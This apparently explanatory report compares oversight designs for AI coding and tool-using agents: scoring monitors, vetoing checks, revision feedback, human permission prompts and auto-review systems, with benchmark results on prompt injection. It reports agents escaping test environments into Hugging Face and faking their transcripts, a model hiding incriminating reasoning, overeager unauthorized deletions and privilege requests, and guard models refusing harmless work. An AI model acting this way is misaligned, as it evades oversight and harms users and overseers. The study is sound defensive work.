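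*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes such a system at OpenAI. After internal coding sessions ended, a language model read the agents' tool use and written reasoning and sent suspicious sessions to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by September the company had extended monitoring to all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involved tools, which took significant computing power.

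OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers and a human response. The layers are probes on the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it works), a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The stated purpose is to let responders step in before an incident escalates, which is more ambitious than reading transcripts after the session ends.

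Some of the evidence that a scoring check would work comes from an incident in which it wasn't switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was judging its own product with hindsight, but its estimate suggests that some serious incidents build up slowly enough for a flag to be useful.

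A company can also use monitoring to compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop could come from misbehavior that the monitor missed. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also did better on OpenAI's separate alignment tests.

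Agents can also tamper with the text a monitor reads. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. According to Henry, about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all small in scale, and METR couldn't rule out better fakes it had missed.

Both companies are therefore turning to monitors that examine the model's internals. Lindsey (2026) explains Anthropic's reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update*. As models improve, they do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. A monitor that reads only outputs and written reasoning misses more and more of this thinking.

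*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for this, which translates activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt version is close, the text must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these texts revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards a text for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not for being true, so the researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

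Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, and Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The best argument for scoring is probably that a signal that is wrong too often to block anyone's work can still help reviewers decide where to look. The argument weakens if developers train models against the same signal, because a model may then learn to avoid triggering it.

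### How a score becomes a veto

Anyone who acts on a score has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful. Blocking it wastes $C_{\text{block}}$ if it was harmless, which has probability $1 - p$. Allowing it costs $C_{\text{harm}}$ if it was harmful, which has probability $p$. Blocking is cheaper on average when $p\,C_{\text{harm}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$, or:

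$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{harm}}}$$

If a wrong block wastes 5 minutes and a missed harm wastes 500, the check should block any action whose probability of harm is above $5/505$, or about 1%. That includes an action that is 98% likely to be harmless. On average, one in 50 such actions would be harmful, so allowing all 50 would waste 500 minutes, while blocking them all would waste 245 minutes on 49 wrong blocks.

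The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 1% of the actions scored at 1% are harmful. Many scores aren't calibrated. For example, the check in *SafeHarness* gives every action it considers safe a fixed score of 0.15. If the formula treated that score as a probability, it would be far above 1%, and the formula would block everything the agent did.

Calibration can also fail when a check is used in a new workplace. Claude Code's check on actions has two stages, a fast filter that leans toward blocking and a slower step that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones that overeager agents had proposed. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a flagged action has about a 1.1% chance of being harmful, just enough to justify blocking at the costs above. If one in 10,000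 is harmful, the chance is about 0.1%, and blocking loses money.

The consequences of a wrong decision matter as much as the probabilities. With both stages in use, Claude Code's check flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the harmful ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, assuming that 10 are harmful and each wrong block wastes 5 minutes.

| What blocks the action | Total cost if a missed harm costs 500 minutes | Total cost if a missed harm costs 50,000 minutes |
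|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 minutes | 500,000 minutes |
| The fast filter alone | about 4,600 minutes | about 37,200 minutes |
| Both stages | about 1,050 minutes | about 85,200 minutes |

The two-stage check is much better when a missed harm means a day of lost work, and the filter that flags more readily is better when it means months. The two are equally good at about 65 hours of lost work. No single verdict from the developer could suit both customers, so the example supports letting the accountable party choose. The exact point where they are equal is uncertain because the miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

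The losses are often hard to estimate, and they may fall on different people. The programmer who sets the threshold loses the 5 minutes, while the colleague whose branch disappears loses the 500. If the programmer counts only their own time, the formula will set the threshold far too high.

### Harm that a later flag can't undo

The main objection to scoring, and the starting point for supporters of a veto, is that a later flag can't undo an irreversible action. Supporters of scoring reply that most of what an agent does is reversible. Anthropic relies on this in Claude Code, which can edit files inside the user's project without the model-based check because the user can review the edits in version control, which keeps earlier versions. Reading and searching files also skip the check because they change nothing.

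Suppose a monitor reliably notices a wrongly deleted branch, and restoring it from a backup takes 10 minutes. A wrong deletion then wastes 10 minutes instead of 500, so the threshold rises from 1% to $5/15$, or about 33%. Most of the actions that a strict veto would have stopped can now go ahead.

But showing that most actions are reversible doesn't answer the objection, which is about harm. If 99% of an agent's actions are reversible and the other 1% could each destroy a business, nearly all of the expected damage lies in that 1%, where monitoring helps least. Reversal also depends on someone noticing in time. A developer can cancel a leaked password, but that won't undo what a thief has already done with it.

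When a harm takes many steps, a fast shutdown brings a check that only scores closer to one that can block. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough to stop an attack that takes a day to prepare, if the monitor is running and someone gives the order. It is too slow for a single delete command, which takes less than a second. OpenAI lists sandboxes and blocking safeguards alongside its monitors, so it doesn't rely on flags alone.

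## The case for a check that asks the agent to revise

Many risky plans contain a legitimate task as well as a harmful part. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to publish a summary report whose draft still contains private identifiers. A veto protects the identifiers, but the user gets no report. A check that only scores lets the report go out with the identifiers. A check that asks for revision returns the draft and explains the problem, the agent removes the identifiers, and the check examines the new version before anyone can read it.

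Substitution could in principle save the report too, but the check would have to write the corrected version itself. With revision, the agent writes it, and the check only has to detect a problem and describe it. Sha's sorting program similarly relied on work being easier to check than to do.

Revision helps only if the check detects the harmful part, the agent acts on the objection, and the task can be finished safely. The evidence that all three conditions hold is fairly strong for prompt injection and weak for most other hazards.

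### Verdicts alone seldom save the task

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, began by testing existing guard models, which judge whether an input or action is safe. They used Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated jobs into which an attacker inserts instructions. In one job, the user asks for a wind tunnel test of a new aircraft design, and the inserted text tells the agent to use the attacker's tool instead.

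On average, the guard models detected 58.57% of the attacks. The agent avoided fewer than 37.26% of those detected, and it completed the user's task in fewer than 2.31% of cases. Only about a fifth of all attacks were therefore both detected and avoided. Attack success stayed high and task success stayed low even when the guard models' verdicts were fed back into the agent's context.

An agent that receives only a verdict of "unsafe" can't determine whether the problem lies in the user's request, the inserted text or the choice of tool, so it has little basis for deciding whether to give up or try something else.

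### How TRIAD works

Sun and colleagues built a framework called TRIAD to supply the missing information. Its guard model, Tri-Guard, examines every tool call before it runs. At step $t$, Tri-Guard reads the history $H_{t-1}$, the agent's written plan $p_t$, the proposed call $a_t$ and the list of available tools $T$. It returns written feedback $e_t$ and a decision $d_t$:

$$(e_t, d_t) = g_\theta(H_{t-1}, p_t, a_t, T), \qquad d_t \in \{\text{proceed}, \text{update}, \text{refuse}\}$$

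What happens next depends on the decision:

- **Proceed.** The harness runs the call, adds the result to the history and moves on to the next step.
- **Refuse.** The agent receives the feedback and an instruction to call no tools. It explains in plain text why it can't help, and the run ends.
- **Update.** The agent receives the feedback and proposes a new plan and call, which Tri-Guard examines in the same way.

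The agent can revise at most three times in one step. If Tri-Guard returns "update" a third time, the run ends and the last proposal never executes. This rarely happens. A call runs only after Tri-Guard returns "proceed", so TRIAD can still block a call as a veto would, but it also lets the agent try again.

The feedback covers the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the proposed tool call, whether the call matches the user's goal, and any security concerns. In the wind tunnel case, the feedback would be that the user asked for an aerodynamic test, that the inserted text had misled the agent, and that the chosen tool did not help with the test.

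This feedback goes into a temporary context. Once a proposal passes, only that proposal and its result enter the permanent history, so rejected plans don't pile up there. But the attacker's text stays in the history, and the agent rereads it at every later step.

### How Tri-Guard learned to ask for a revision

Sun and colleagues took tasks from four existing safety benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite many of them as longer jobs with tools, which gave them 5,288 tasks. Agents then carried out these tasks in simulated environments. The researchers chose GPT-4o for the tasks containing injected instructions because it follows some of these instructions and resists others, which gave them examples of both. For openly harmful requests, they chose models that were more likely to comply.

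The correct decision for each run depended on the type of task and the tools the agent had called. The label was "proceed" if the agent had stuck to a harmless task, "update" if an injection had diverted it from one, and "refuse" if the user's own request was harmful. These labels assume that a harmless task is always worth continuing after an injection.

GPT-5.4 then wrote feedback and a decision for each run, and the researchers threw out every example in which its decision differed from the label. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, to reproduce the rest. If $x_i$ is the input for example $i$, $y_i$ is the feedback and decision that the model should write, and $w_i$ is the weight of the example, training minimizes:

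$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_i w_i \sum_{\tau} \log p_\theta(y_{i,\tau} \mid y_{i,<\tau},\, x_i)}{\sum_i w_i\, |y_i|}$$

The inner sum runs over the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weight is larger when the teacher, GPT-5.4, assigned a high average probability to its own answer, so Tri-Guard learns more from those examples. Filtering by label removes wrong decisions, but a confident and mistaken explanation could still get through.

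### What TRIAD achieved

The main test paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions, for 2,040 cases. The attacker's text sits in the user's request in direct injection and in a tool's output in indirect injection. Attackers can seldom edit a user's request, so Sun and colleagues treat direct injection as a stress test. An attack counted as successful once the agent ran the attacker's tool, even if the agent later backed out. A task counted as finished only if the agent completed every required step.

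They tested four agents, built on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. The table averages the results over the agents and both kinds of injection.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.45% | 28.45% |
| TRIAD with TS-Guard | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| TRIAD with untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 10.42% | 68.60% |

TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe* (Mou and colleagues), stopped more attacks than Tri-Guard when used inside TRIAD, but agents finished fewer tasks with it than with no check. Under indirect injection, the Qwen3-32B agent with TS-Guard refused 94.63% of the tasks and finished 0.59%. The comparison is a little unfair to TS-Guard, which was not trained to make TRIAD's three-way decision. Still, the result suggests that a revision loop achieves little if its guard model treats every mixed plan as harmful.

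The untrained Qwen3.5-9B had the same fault. Training it to become Tri-Guard nearly doubled the number of successful attacks and raised the share of finished tasks from 26.4% to 68.6%. For every 100 attacked tasks, that is about 5 more successful attacks and 42 more finished tasks. The training is worthwhile only if a successful attack does less harm than about 8.5 finished tasks do good. That may be true if the attack misdirects a calendar invitation, but it is very unlikely if the attack leaks a customer database.

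The gain in task success also differs widely between agents, which the averages don't show. Under indirect injection, TRIAD raised the Qwen3-32B agent's task success from 1.57% to 61.59%. Revision can save few additional tasks for an agent that already resists most injections. The GPT-5.1 agent finished 70.42% of its tasks without a check, and TRIAD raised this only to 72.75%, though it also cut attack success from 27.43% to 11.37%.

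The other test, AgentHarm, consists of openly harmful jobs and harmless counterparts. Sun and colleagues combined the two into one score. If $H$ is the agent's score on harmful jobs and $B$ its score on harmless ones, both between 0 and 1, then:

$$HS = \frac{2B(1-H)}{B + (1-H)}$$

The score is high only if the agent does well on harmless jobs and badly on harmful ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, TRIAD raised the average score from 62.42 to 80.92. For GPT-5.1 the score fell from 80.31 to 79.73, because the agent already refused most harmful jobs and TRIAD made it refuse more harmless ones. This test supports Tri-Guard's "refuse" decision more than it supports revision, since an openly harmful request has no legitimate part that a revision could keep.

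### Aborting against giving feedback

A fairer test of revision keeps the guard model the same and changes only what happens after it flags an action. Mou and colleagues came close to this by putting the guard model TS-Guard into both LlamaFirewall, which ends the run when it detects an attack, and their own system, which returns TS-Guard's analysis to the agent. They tested both systems on Agent Security Bench and on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, office and messaging tasks with injected instructions.

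| Test | Agent | Attack success, abort → feedback | Tasks finished, abort → feedback | Extra tasks per extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 0.95% → 1.16% | 20.79% → 42.78% | 105 |
| AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.05% → 1.79% | 36.46% → 42.72% | 8 |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect | GPT-4o | 5.50% → 6.19% | 46.63% → 49.01% | 3 |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.50% → 7.00% | 50.00% → 58.12% | 16 |
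| Agent Security Bench, direct | GPT-4o | 5.50% → 6.76% | 2.75% → 18.87% | 13 |
| Agent Security Bench, direct | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.75% → 7.25% | 4.00% → 30.00% | 17 |

Feedback saved tasks in all six comparisons and let slightly more attacks through in all six. The last column gives the break-even point. If feedback adds $\Delta U$ finished tasks and $\Delta A$ successful attacks per 100 attacked runs, it is the better choice when

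$$\frac{\text{cost of a successful attack}}{\text{value of a finished task}} < \frac{\Delta U}{\Delta A}$$

The ratio of 105 is the least reliable because its denominator is a difference of 0.21 points, or a handful of cases. The other ratios suggest that feedback is better if an attack does no more harm than losing a few finished tasks, and that aborting is better if the harm is equivalent to losing dozens.

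With GPT-4o, feedback raised task success by only 2.38 points over aborting on indirect injection in Agent Security Bench. The agent finished 48.00% of those tasks without any check, and aborting barely lowered that rate, so feedback had little room to improve it. Direct injection left much more room, since aborting reduced task success from 12.50% to 2.75%.

LlamaFirewall also included a filter on the agent's inputs, which may have ended some runs that TS-Guard would have allowed. Some of the advantage attributed to feedback could therefore come from removing that filter.

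### How much the reasons add

A check could also send an action back without reasons and leave the agent to guess what was wrong. Mou and colleagues compared feedback with and without reasons, using the Qwen2.5-14B agent under indirect injection. With no check, 86.5% of attacks succeeded. A bare safety rating reduced this to 26.04%, and TS-Guard's full analysis reduced it to 7.00%. The bare rating barely changed the share of the user's tasks that the agent finished, which was 52.25% with no check and 52.45% with the rating. The full analysis raised it to 58.12%.

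Zhao and colleagues went further and tested a check that gave irrelevant reasons. Their original check predicted the consequences of an action, blocked the action if the consequences looked too risky, and asked the agent to revise it. The altered version made decisions the same way but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. They scored agents out of 100 on safety, meaning staying within their permissions, and on completing the task. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered the completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern, while Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both.

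For two of the three agents, then, the block provided safety even without good reasons, but good reasons helped the agents find another way to finish the task. Reasons may matter more for safety under prompt injection, because an agent that doesn't know which text to distrust can keep following it.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) compares bare denials with denials that include a reason, using five models. When the agent could meet a missing requirement, for example by looking up a user or getting confirmation, the reason made it more likely to do so and try again. Agents recovered 9.1% of denied actions when given a reason, up from 5.5% with bare denials ($p = 0.02$). Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9% ($p = 0.13$), which could easily be chance. Recovery could never reach 100%, since some of the denials were presumably correct.

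Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their own company's tool and also got a mixed result. They used 426 written answers, rather than actions, that had scored below 7 out of 10 on a set of responsible-AI measures. Three of the eight measures, including transparency, failed almost everywhere, so the useful comparison covers the five that the researchers call fixable, which include safety, privacy and reliability. On those five, blocking an answer and asking again without an explanation fixed 79.8% of answers, while returning the evaluation to the model and asking it to repair its answer fixed 86.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying again, and the reasons added about 7 percentage points.

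They then gave agents 400 scenarios involving tool calls. Without a check, the agents made unsafe calls at a rate of 10.6%. A check before each call lowered this to 7.7%, and adding plan revision lowered it to 7.1%. The drop from 7.7% to 7.1% was far from significant ($p = 0.614$). If revision had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 61% of the time. But the agents revised only 31 plans in the whole experiment, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit.

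The experiment also cannot show whether revision saved any tasks. Task completion is 70% to 71% in the paper's text but 34% to 38% in one of its charts, and the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, completion is nearly the same whether or not the agent could revise.

Feedback can even make an agent repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small language models all became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in their context. When the models chose the most probable text, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript. These were ordinary tool errors, but TRIAD's feedback also quotes the rejected call, so it might cause the same problem in a small agent.

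### Newer agents, and hazards without an attacker

Several later experiments used stronger agents. The most favorable of them is in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which presents DeAction, a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen. DeAction quickly approves actions that clearly serve the user's task and analyzes the rest more carefully. If it finds a problem, it returns its analysis to the agent, which can correct the action up to three times.

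DeAction cut the success rate of injection attacks on an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6% and raised the agent's task success under attack from 44% to 76%. On tasks with no attack, its success fell from 42.9% to 40.7%. OpenAI's computer-use agent already completed 82% of tasks under attack, and DeAction raised this only to 84%, a small gain like the one TRIAD brought to GPT-5.1.

*ToolSafe* has performed worse on newer agents. *MAS-Guard* (2026) reports that it lowered average utility for two of them, one built on GPT-5.6-Terra. Utility fell from 50.0% to 40.5% for one agent and from 59.0% to 44.6% for the other. Sun and colleagues had also found that Kimi-2.5 finished 57.72% of indirectly attacked tasks without a check but only 10.05% with *ToolSafe*. This may be partly because *ToolSafe* requires the agent to write tool calls as plain text, whereas newer models are trained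 to use a structured format. With GPT-5.1, most of the calls never ran.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with office-style workflows, blocking actions and asking the agent to revise them raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but lowered the completion scores of three by 1.2 to 8.4 points. When the agents could consult the same predictions but ignore them, safety scores rose for two agents and fell for two. This is evidence that a check that asks for revision also needs the power to block actions. In simulated household tasks, though, blocking and revising increased the share of tasks finished safely for only one agent, Gemini-3.7-Flash.

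The weakest results come from hazards that nobody planted as an attack. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) took desktop tasks that an agent could already do and changed the surroundings so that the easiest route caused damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history that now also contains entries from other sites, which should stay.

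The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a check based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which allowed the agent up to three proposals at each point. The agent still finished 28 tasks safely, and unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The check turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted a run that would have been safe.

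Revision rarely had a chance to work here because the check seldom detected the danger. It classified 79.9% of actions correctly across the whole benchmark, but only half of the actions from the altered tasks. Deleting shared branches is the same kind of hazard, since the request is reasonable, there is no attacker and the command looks like progress. The check can ask the agent to revise that command only if it detects that the server is shared.

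### The price in delay and missed attacks

Revision is slower than a simple verdict because the guard model has to write an explanation and the agent may have to plan again. With the Qwen3-32B agent, TRIAD increased the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.54 seconds. At that average, 200 steps would take an extra 17 minutes. DeAction accounted for 7.2 of the average step's 28.1 seconds. In Zhao and colleagues' office workflows, blocking and revising used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without a check.

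When an agent is under attack, feedback offsets some of this overhead by reducing the number of steps the agent takes. Mou and colleagues found that feedback increased the amount of text GPT-4o read by 36% but cut the steps per task from 6.37 to 3.79. They attribute the reduction to agents no longer wasting steps on the attacker's goals, so it would not occur in runs without an attack.

Revision also gives a harmful plan more chances to get past the check. Suppose the check misses a harmful action with probability $m$, the agent keeps proposing equally harmful ones, and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one of three proposals gets through is:

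$$1 - (1 - m)^3$$

At the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured for overeager actions, this comes to about 43%. That figure is pessimistic because an agent that accepts the objection won't propose the same harm again. In Mou and colleagues' tests, attack success was at most 1.5 percentage points higher with feedback than with aborting, so agents usually did change course.

A case from Zhao and colleagues shows that asking an agent to revise its plan can fail even when the agent cooperates. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked this and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the check put the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the pour even though the strip was still live. A check that compared each new proposal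 with the one it had rejected could have caught the agent's return to the blocked action.

For prompt injection, designers can avoid some of these drawbacks by acting earlier. *$S^3$* (2026) describes a system that removes injected text from a tool's output before the agent reads it, so the agent can carry on with the user's task and has no bad plan to revise. This also addresses a weakness of TRIAD, which leaves the attacker's text in the history. But the system can also remove harmless text that the agent needs, and it can't help with a hazard like the shared branches, where the agent has read nothing malicious.

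## The case for escalating to a person or a second reviewer

The user knows which branches they meant, and the agent can't learn this from a check's objection. The user could settle the matter in a few seconds, so there is an obvious case for pausing the run and asking. A designer can also pass the decision to a second reviewer, usually another model, which answers faster and doesn't tire but has to infer what the user wanted.

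### Why the decision might need a person

Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that Claude Code's check had allowed. In most cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but every version did more harm than good.

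Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up stale branches or cancel old jobs on a shared cluster. Each request authorized some targets and left similar ones off limits, such as a colleague's branches. The check let through 17 of 22 unauthorized actions in the branch tasks, and 64 of the 91 it evaluated across all four kinds of task. Because the researchers chose cases close to the boundary of what was authorized, these figures are weak evidence of the miss rate in ordinary work.

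People also want to make certain decisions themselves because they will have to answer for them. For this reason, Arkin and his colleagues let only a human commander override a military robot's rules, and some programmers treat coding agents similarly. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several Anthropic customers. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when an agent works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads the review before it goes out.

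### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file edits. Before changing that default, Anthropic tested how well people answer such prompts. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

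The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the disagreements, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught 6. If they had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

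The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the testers' decline, but it doesn't explain why they approved about five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose own database is at stake. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so a model could recognize them without knowing anything about the user. This meant the study didn't test the main advantage of asking a person, which is that they know what they authorized. It also measured only missed dangers, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between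 the testers and the check was 75 percentage points, so real developers could do far better than the testers and still miss more obvious dangers than the check.

A low catch rate also affects when a prompt is worth its cost. Suppose that answering a prompt costs $C_{\text{ask}}$, and that the person catches a share $h$ of harmful actions and approves every harmless one. If the action is harmful with probability $p$, the average cost of asking is:

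$$C_{\text{ask}} + p\,(1-h)\,C_{\text{harm}}$$

As before, the expected loss is $p\,C_{\text{harm}}$ from allowing an action and $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$ from blocking it. The earlier figures were 500 minutes for $C_{\text{harm}}$ and 5 minutes for $C_{\text{block}}$, and we assume a prompt takes half a minute. If the person catches every harmful action, asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between 0.1% and 90%. If the person catches 13.6% of them, that range shrinks to between about 0.7% and 1.0%. Below the range, allowing the action has the lowest expected loss, and above it, blocking without asking does.

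### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, than with a shell command in the middle of a job. A designer could therefore escalate a few decisions about scope, such as whether a cleanup includes the shared server, and leave individual commands to another check. This works only if the plan is specific, because a user who approves "delete the old branches" hasn't specified which copies the agent may delete.

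Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything, so that rule removes most of the protection.

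### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have struggled for decades with doctors overriding prescribing software when it warns that two drugs interact. A recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings.

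Many of these overrides are correct. At one academic medical center in the review, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later assessment found 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant. But overriding can become automatic. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to overlook true ones.

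More alerts seem to make this worse. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research showing that clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a visit. If that decline compounds, clinicians accept the fifth alert about a quarter as often as the first. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared different nurses, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

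The medical center withdrew its system and made the criteria more selective. Alert volume fell by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new system more readily. Other proposals include ranking alerts by severity and requiring a written reason for overriding a serious one, but the evidence for these comes from single hospitals.

A drug alert differs from an ordinary Claude Code prompt because software has already judged the order suspicious, yet clinicians still override most alerts. Sending people only the suspicious cases may therefore not hold their attention if most turn out to be harmless.

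### Claude Code's auto mode

The alternative is to have another model decide first, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

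Anthropic documents a fixed order of steps, and the first one that applies settles what happens to an action:

1. The user's own rules can allow the action, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command.
2. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. The exceptions include edits to protected files, such as the scripts that run when a terminal opens.
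3. Everything else goes to the two-stage check, including shell commands and web requests. Both stages read the same material, but only the second reasons before it decides.
4. If the second stage also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block.

After repeated denials, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

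In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch between the request and the role.

Anthropic designed the denial in step 4 to include the check's reason, but since version 2.1.208 the agent in most sessions receives only the words "Blocked by classifier". The experiments on revision suggest that an agent will find it harder to finish the task without an explanation. But the fixed text also gives a hijacked agent less help in getting past the check.

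The check reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file searches. It doesn't read the agent's prose, because the agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was definitely its own, and a reviewer might accept the claim. It also doesn't read tool outputs, such as web pages, because they could contain a prompt injection.

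Anthropic tested the check with other inputs on a set of overeager actions. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made it perform worse. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Without tool outputs, the check can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the check can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented it. A newer rule addresses one version of this problem by having the check block a forced delete of a whole folder if the command gives the folder's name as a variable and the value appeared only in earlier output. The agent can clear the block by writing out the path, which the check can then judge.

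The exemption for edits inside the project leaves a different gap. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the agent's 253 state-changing actions were file edits that skipped the check, and 51 of those were unauthorized. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them in version control. That reason is sound for source code but much weaker for a file that controls a live system.

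### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, so a separate agent should decide whether to approve an action.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a main agent that works in a sandbox, where it can run commands and edit permitted folders without review. When it needs to go outside the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked server, it requests approval. A second Codex agent reads the request, approves or denies it, and gives its reasons. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Repeated denials end the turn.

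After a denial, the user can select it from a list and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

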